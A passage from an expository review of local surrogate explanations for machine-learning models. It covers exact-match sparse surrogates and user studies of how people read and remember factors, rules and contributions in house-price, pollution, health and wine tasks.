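Hinges are also harder to summarise. HF-LIME takes the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and then combines the hinges for the same attribute. Simply adding the coefficients can give a badly wrong result. For example, a straight line with a slope of 2 can consist of one hinge with a coefficient of 2 above some value and another with a coefficient of −2 below it, and these coefficients add up to zero. Showing people the separate pieces is safer, as with the price per square foot above and below 2,500.

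### Local surrogates that match the prediction exactly

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) keep the surrogate linear but require it to use at most *k* attributes and to equal the model's prediction for the case. Each attribute is a yes-or-no condition, coded as +1 if the case meets it and −1 if not.

In one example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%. The explanation has a factor of −3 points for a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30% and −11 points for a credit history of at least ten years. The applicant meets the first condition but not the second, so the contributions are −3 and +11. These add up to exactly 8, which leaves no difference to explain to the applicant.

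Subtracting the gap at this case from an ordinary surrogate's constant is an easy way to get an exact match there. If the gaps average zero over the neighbourhood, this raises the mean squared gap by the square of the amount subtracted. The "faithfulness correction" row that Wang and colleagues sketch does much the same. Koriche and colleagues instead require the exact match when choosing the factors, so the factors can adjust to it.

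They judge the result by its *relevance error*. Among altered cases for which the surrogate gives the same estimate, this is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and its prediction for the original case, divided by four. A low value means that applicants with the same explained rate really do get similar rates from the model. Minimising this directly is intractable for neural networks, so they minimise the ordinary squared gap and prove that the relevance error is at most

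$$(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$$

times the squared gap, which they also divide by four. Here σ controls how closely the altered cases cluster around the original. With four attributes the multiplier is 16 when σ is 0, meaning that all combinations are equally likely, but only 1.7 when σ is 2. The guarantee is therefore worth little for a wide neighbourhood.

In the experiments, an exact solver found the best explanation within seconds for small and medium-sized problems, and a faster approximate method was nearly as good. Both had lower relevance errors than LIME, which stayed within the limit on attributes but did not match the model's prediction for the case being explained. MAPLE, another local method, regularly exceeded the limit and often missed the prediction too. LIME sometimes had a smaller average gap over the neighbourhood, as expected, because it doesn't have to match any particular case.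 The better choice depends on whether the reader wants an explanation of one decision or a guide to similar cases.

The yes-or-no conditions also limit what people can do with the explanation. An applicant whose debt ratio falls from 29% to 25% still meets the same condition, so the estimate stays at 8% even if the model would offer a lower rate. Turning a continuous attribute into a condition removes the factor per unit, as LIME's bins do.

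## Testing what people understand from the factors

A surrogate that closely matches its model can still be useless to someone who misreads or forgets the factors. Researchers usually test people's understanding with *forward simulation*, in which a person sees a case's attributes and predicts the model's output. An answer is correct if it matches that output, even if the model is wrong.

The best-known early experiments on visible coefficients are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), which used New York housing prices. People who could see the coefficients of a model with few attributes were better at predicting its output, but seeing coefficients also made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) calls this surprising. One possible reason is that people busy multiplying numbers pay less attention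 to whether a case is unusual. Forward simulation can't detect this problem, because someone who recognises the model's mistake and someone who shares it can predict the same output.

### How to run the test

Bo and colleagues based their screen on the one from 2021, but changed it to show the surrogate and the model separately. Their test runs as follows:

1. People work through a tutorial and answer questions about the screen. Those who fail do not continue.
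2. For each case, the first page shows only the attribute values. People estimate both the surrogate's output and the model's.
3. The second page adds the factors and the surrogate's calculation, and people estimate the model's output again.
4. The third page reveals the model's prediction, so that people can learn from their errors.
5. After the last case, people write down the factors from memory.

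On the first page, people can type in the factors they remember and the screen calculates the result, so their answers depend more on memory than on mental arithmetic. Wang and colleagues reused this procedure with 20 cases per person instead of 30. Brian Lim of the National University of Singapore co-wrote both papers and the two 2026 papers by Bin Rawshan, so nearly all the evidence in this section comes from one research group.

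Predicting the surrogate and predicting the model are separate outcomes, as a sample screen from the survey of Wang and colleagues illustrates. For one hour in Beijing, the surrogate's estimate of PM10 was 273 micrograms and the model's prediction was 300. Before seeing the factors, the person in the sample guessed 290 for the surrogate and 419 for the model. After seeing them, the person guessed 274 for the model. That is 26 below the model's prediction but only 1 above the surrogate's estimate, which suggests simple copying. In general,

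$$\text{answer} - \text{prediction} = (\text{answer} - \text{estimate}) + \text{gap}$$

and in this case −26 = 1 + (−27).

Someone who remembers every factor perfectly reduces the first term on the right to zero, leaving only the gap. If the two terms are unrelated and average zero, the mean square of the total error is the sum of their mean squares. Suppose people's typical error about the surrogate is 30 micrograms and the surrogate's typical gap is 20. Their typical error about the model is then √(900 + 400), or about 36. A perfectly faithful surrogate would reduce this to 30, while perfect recall of the existing factors would reduce it to 20. An analyst who measures only the total error can't tell whether to improve people's understanding of the surrogate or the surrogate's fit to the model.

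### House prices with four kinds of factors

Bo and colleagues tested how well 160 people could estimate the prices that a random forest predicted for houses in King County. Each person learned from one kind of surrogate: global, group, incremental (shared factors plus a few changes for large houses) or local. The houses came from a set of 100, half of which had at least 2,500 square feet, and the average price was about $590,000. The table shows how far people's estimates were, on average, from the forest's predictions.

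| | Global factors | Group, incremental or local factors |
|---|---|---|
| With the explanation in view | $145,100 | $66,000 |
| Without it | $270,100 | $172,600 |

The top row is weak evidence of understanding, because people could see the surrogate's estimate and copy it. Based on the gaps reported earlier for small and large houses, copying would have produced an average error of roughly $81,000 with global factors and $54,000 with the other kinds, if the test houses were typical of their size. People with the other kinds had errors close to that estimate, but people with global factors had much larger errors than copying would have produced. Perhaps the test houses had unusually large gaps, or perhaps people who had watched the global surrogate miss repeatedly tried to correct its estimate and often made it worse. Reporting the surrogates' own gaps on the same 100 houses would show which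 explanation is right.

The bottom row is better evidence because people answered before seeing the explanation for that house, but their errors were still large, at 46% of the average price with global factors and 29% with the others. The study also had no group without explanations. Everyone saw the forest's price after each answer, so people could have learned a lot about prices from the examples alone. But all the groups got the same feedback, so it can't easily explain the $97,500 difference between them.

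People's errors in reproducing the surrogate's output were $134,200 with group or incremental factors and $231,600 with global or local ones. Bo and colleagues had expected people to reproduce the global surrogate best, because it has only four factors and a constant. Both errors are well above the gaps between the surrogates and the forest, so for most participants, failing to reproduce the formula probably reduced accuracy more than those gaps did.

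The format may have made the formula harder to reproduce than necessary. The screen multiplied factors by raw values, so a typical estimate was the sum of large positive contributions and a large negative constant (about −$1.04 million in the global surrogate). A small error in a factor could therefore change the estimate a lot. In the group surrogate, a house of grade 6 with a factor of $120,000 gets $720,000 for its grade, and someone who remembers the factor as $110,000 is off by $60,000. If the screen had multiplied the factor by the deviation from an average grade of, say, 7.5, the same error would change the estimate by only $15,000.

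The recall task supports this explanation to some extent. People remembered most of the factors about equally well whichever surrogate they had used, but those with incremental factors were closer on the constant than those with global or local ones, by an average of $456,000. An average price would probably be easier to remember than minus a million dollars. But Bo and colleagues used only raw values and Wang and colleagues used only deviations, so neither study shows how much measuring from the average helps.

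On large houses, people who had learned from local factors were about $105,000 less accurate without the explanation than people who had learned from group or incremental factors. The local factors had not given them a rule they could apply to other houses.

Incremental factors gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. People who had learned from global or incremental factors took about 47 seconds to answer without the explanation, compared with 56 seconds for those with group or local factors. Participants rated all four kinds as somewhat helpful, with an average of 0.84 on a scale from −3 to 3 and no significant differences. Asking only for these ratings would therefore have missed a difference of nearly $100,000 in accuracy.

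All these results come from people who passed screening questions on reading the explanations. The questions asked them to pick out values, factors and contributions, and to find the surrogate's estimate to within 10%. Of the 496 people who took the screening, 336 failed. For a public audience, that failure rate may matter more than any difference between the four surrogates.

### Learning factors for a second prediction

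Wang and colleagues tested whether people who know one set of factors can learn a related set more easily. In their first experiment, 400 people worked on either health risk or air pollution. Each person learned the factors for one prediction, such as PM2.5, and also answered questions about a second, such as PM10. For the second prediction, people saw one of four things: no explanation, the factors for the first prediction, a separate set of factors, or the first factors with a scale for each. The second experiment, with 222 people, kept the prediction the same but changed some attributes, for example from body mass index to weight and height. In place of the scales, it used a matrix that translated one set of attributes into the other.

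They ran 70 statistical tests in each experiment and, to limit false positives, lowered the cut-off for significance to *p* ≤ .0205 in the first experiment and *p* ≤ .0114 in the second. The table applies these cut-offs to the differences between the kinds of explanation. "Partly" means that the overall difference missed the cut-off, but the differences between explanations depended significantly on whether a question concerned the first or the second set.

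| Outcome | Two predictions, pollution | Two predictions, health | Two sets of attributes, pollution | Two sets of attributes, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the surrogate | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Answering closer to the right surrogate than to the other one | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Recalling the first factors | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recalling the second factors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
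| Knowing how the two sets are related | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rating the explanation as helpful for the second set | Yes | No | No | No |

The second row measures whether people mix up the two formulas. In the hour from the first worked example, the surrogates estimated 364 for PM2.5 and 395 for PM10. An answer of 390 for PM10 is 5 away from the right estimate and 26 away from the wrong one, so it gets a good score. An answer of 366 would suggest that the person had applied the PM2.5 factors to PM10. In interviews with 16 students before the first experiment, some made this mistake, reusing the factors they already knew when they had no explanation for the second prediction.

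Averaging over both sets makes the "partly" results look weaker than they are. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation for the first set, so the groups should differ mainly on the second. In the second experiment, for instance, the overall *p*-values for predicting the surrogate were .0193 for pollution and .0379 for health, but the differences between explanations clearly varied with the set (*p* of .0003 or less).

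The results for recall of the second factors are weaker than they look, because people without an explanation for the second set never saw those factors and had to guess them, so they were likely to do worse than the others. Comparing the linked explanation with a separate second set is more useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the linked version was best overall. In the first experiment, this fits the results for understanding how the factors are related, which the scales show directly. But for health risk in the second experiment, their summary lists the matrix as equal to separate factors for recalling the second factors and predicting the second surrogate.

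The matrix was also hard for some students to read. Six of the eleven who used it in interviews found the relationships clear, but two others, who studied public administration and nursing, did not understand it. A few interviewees in both experiments preferred separate factors because they were simpler. The scales therefore seem worth trying when two predictions share their attributes, but the case for the matrix is much weaker.

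The size of these benefits is hard to judge because the paper gives the groups' average scores only in charts, and the main score is the logarithm of the error. If participants were split evenly, each combination of explanation and application had about 50 people in the first experiment and 37 in the second, so the study could easily have missed small effects.

The main score, which the paper calls "decision faithfulness", has a more basic problem. It measures how close people's answers are to the surrogate's estimate instead of the model's prediction. In the sample screen, the person who answered 274 was only 1 away from the surrogate's estimate and would score very well. Someone who had learned that the surrogate tends to be too low and answered 300, exactly the model's prediction, would be 27 away and score much worse. A good score therefore shows that people can reproduce the explanation.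 Whether they can also predict the model depends on how close the surrogate is to it, and for diabetes the surrogate's estimate typically differs from the network's prediction by about half a standard deviation. The survey asked people to estimate the model's output, so the team could score the same answers against the model's predictions.

### How people read factors and rules

The studies so far have all compared kinds of linear factors. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared factors with a decision tree, which classifies an item using a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11%. Its 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, each described by six attributes. Some people saw factors, some a tree and some a random mixture of the two. The study labelled the classes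 "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep people from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

The factors came from a surrogate model, a logistic regression fitted to the network's answers. If the contributions and the constant add up to more than zero, the surrogate predicts one type, and otherwise the other. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the test cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, and scored people's answers against the network's. Someone who followed the explanation exactly would therefore match the network in about 90% of cases, and someone who guessed would match it in 50%.

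People who had learned from the tree were right in 78.7% of cases for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see it. Without it, both figures fell to 63.9%. People who had learned from factors did about equally well with and without them. On wine, they scored 72.3% without the factors, clearly better than the tree group. On mushrooms, they scored only 65.6% even with the factors in view.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that factors are easier to remember than rules. This is plausible for wine. For mushrooms, a less flattering explanation is that people got so little out of the factors that they had little to lose when the factors disappeared. The surrogate was right in 90% of these cases, but people who saw its numbers on the screen were right about 24 percentage points less often.

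The participants also did a *counterfactual* task, in which they had to change one attribute to make the network switch its answer. This is closer to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know, and it was much harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of cases with factors and 26.8% with the tree. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the two.

Before the main study, 24 students thought aloud while doing both tasks. Bin Rawshan and colleagues sorted what they did into seven strategies:

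| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Factors | Multiplied and added roughly, often skipping small contributions |
| Predict the output | Factors | Judged from the signs of the factors and whether each value looked high or low |
| Predict the output | Tree | Followed the branches from the top |
| Change the output | Factors | Worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by a large factor |
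| Change the output | Factors | Moved an attribute that seemed important until the answer felt different |
| Change the output | Tree | Moved one attribute across the threshold at the top or bottom of its path |
| Change the output | Either | Repeated a change from an earlier case |

One student applied the division to a mushroom with a total of 290 and a height factor of 90. The height had to fall by 290/90, or about 3.2, to bring the total to zero, and the student suggested reducing it by 4. Reducing it slightly more than calculated is sensible because the network's switching point may differ from the surrogate's.

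The visual shortcut for predicting the output resembles the method of factors and deviations. A student who reasons that low alcohol counts against Type 2 is treating a below-average value as a negative contribution, even though the contribution shown on screen is positive because it multiplies the factor by the full value. A table of deviations would quantify the comparison with the average that these students were already making. The shortcut's main weakness is that it largely ignores the size of the factors, so a small contribution can count as much as a large one.

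Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated how well each strategy works by building a simulated reader with imperfect memory, which chooses its strategy by weighing accuracy against time. They adjusted it to match each participant's answers. In the simulation, the visual shortcut was right in 73.3% of wine cases and rough arithmetic in 48.1%. Arithmetic did better for mushrooms, at 62.7% compared with 52.8% for the shortcut. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger numbers in the wine table, which are harder to multiply mentally.

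The simulated reader's overall accuracy was typically within 2 percentage points of people's accuracy on the prediction task. That is a good match, but it doesn't show that people used the same strategies, because a different mix of strategies could produce similar overall accuracy. The 48.1% accuracy for doing the arithmetic is also somewhat suspect, because it is slightly worse than tossing a coin. A direct test would be to teach one group to calculate and another to use the shortcut.

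People read contributions differently when they aren't shown the factors. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 20 students about explanations from LIME and SHAP, using tables with five attributes. When the screen showed signed contributions as bars, all the students used much the same strategy. They looked at the largest bars, considered the smaller ones if the case was close, and chose the side with more weight. When the screen showed only how important each attribute was, without a direction, the students used three different strategies. One was to ignore the attribute values and look for patterns in the importance scores alone, which is a mistake because the same score can go with a high or a low value.

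Signed bars are easy to use because they nearly show the answer. Without the bars, the students tried to remember the contribution of a similar value in an earlier case. One recalled that a pH of 3.9 had counted strongly against a label and judged the new wine from that. A person who has the factor can calculate the contribution for any pH with some arithmetic. This is a good reason to show both columns, because the contributions explain the present case and the factors help with the next one.

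### What the screen shows and what it hides

All of these studies used four to six attributes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied how many of the six wine or mushroom attributes had a nonzero factor. Using three nonzero factors instead of six made no significant difference to people's accuracy, so cutting a short table further may help little. It may also distort the remaining factors, because they then include part of the effect of whatever the analyst leaves out. Bo and colleagues told participants that they had excluded other attributes of the houses because these mattered less to the price. A note like this is worth including, since readers may otherwise assume that the table is complete.

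Rounding makes the numbers easier to remember but can hide small differences. Most numbers on these screens had at most two significant figures. In the first worked example, recalculating the contributions from the rounded factors gave a total of 383 instead of 364. Participants could ignore this error of about 5%, because the survey accepted answers within 10%. Rounding did more harm on the screen for PM10. The scale for sulphur dioxide was 1.1, which changes the factor from 0.3 to 0.33, but the screen rounded the new factor back to 0.3. Nitrogen dioxide had the same problem, with a factor of 1 before and after. The scales therefore appeared to have no effect, although the column was meant to show the change. Showing the factors to two decimal places would have fixed this.

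While trying out the design, Wang and colleagues noticed that a scale of 0.2 looks closer to 1 than a scale of 5 does, although both mean a fivefold difference. They therefore wrote "5× smaller" and "5× bigger", and marked negative scales as opposite in red. This makes the strength of a change easier to see, but anyone doing the calculation has to remember to divide by 5 for "smaller" and multiply by 5 for "bigger".

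The gap is the only part of the screen that helps readers judge how far to trust the rest. Both teams showed it during training as a percentage of the model's prediction, next to the surrogate's estimate. A percentage is easy to understand when predictions are similar in size, but it can mislead when they vary, because a gap of 5 micrograms is 1.3% of a prediction of 377 but 50% of a prediction of 10. For pollution, it would be better to show the gap in micrograms.

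Because the gap varies, adding a line with the average gap for similar cases would also help. For small houses with group factors, it could read "off by $35,000 on average for houses under 2,500 square feet". Readers would then know roughly how far off they might be when they apply the factors to a house whose predicted price they haven't seen.

Showing two totals side by side may confuse people, but the evidence is thin. In interviews with 14 students, Bo and colleagues noticed that some may have been treating the surrogate and the model as the same thing. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues reported no confusion, but their tutorial included a question about which of the two numbers was lower, so those who passed had at least been alerted to the difference. Users of an ordinary product would not get such a question.

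The correction row that Wang and colleagues sketch would avoid the problem by making the two totals match, and a careful reader could still read the gap from it. But it looks like another contribution, although no attribute produced it. Readers also can't work out the correction for a new case until the model has run. Someone who learned from such a screen might remember that the explanation always matched the model's output exactly, and then be surprised when their own calculation didn't. A plain label such as "not explained by these factors" would reduce that risk. Wang and colleagues did not test the row on participants. A test could show half the participants the row and half the visible gap, then ask everyone to predict the model's output for new cases and estimate their error.
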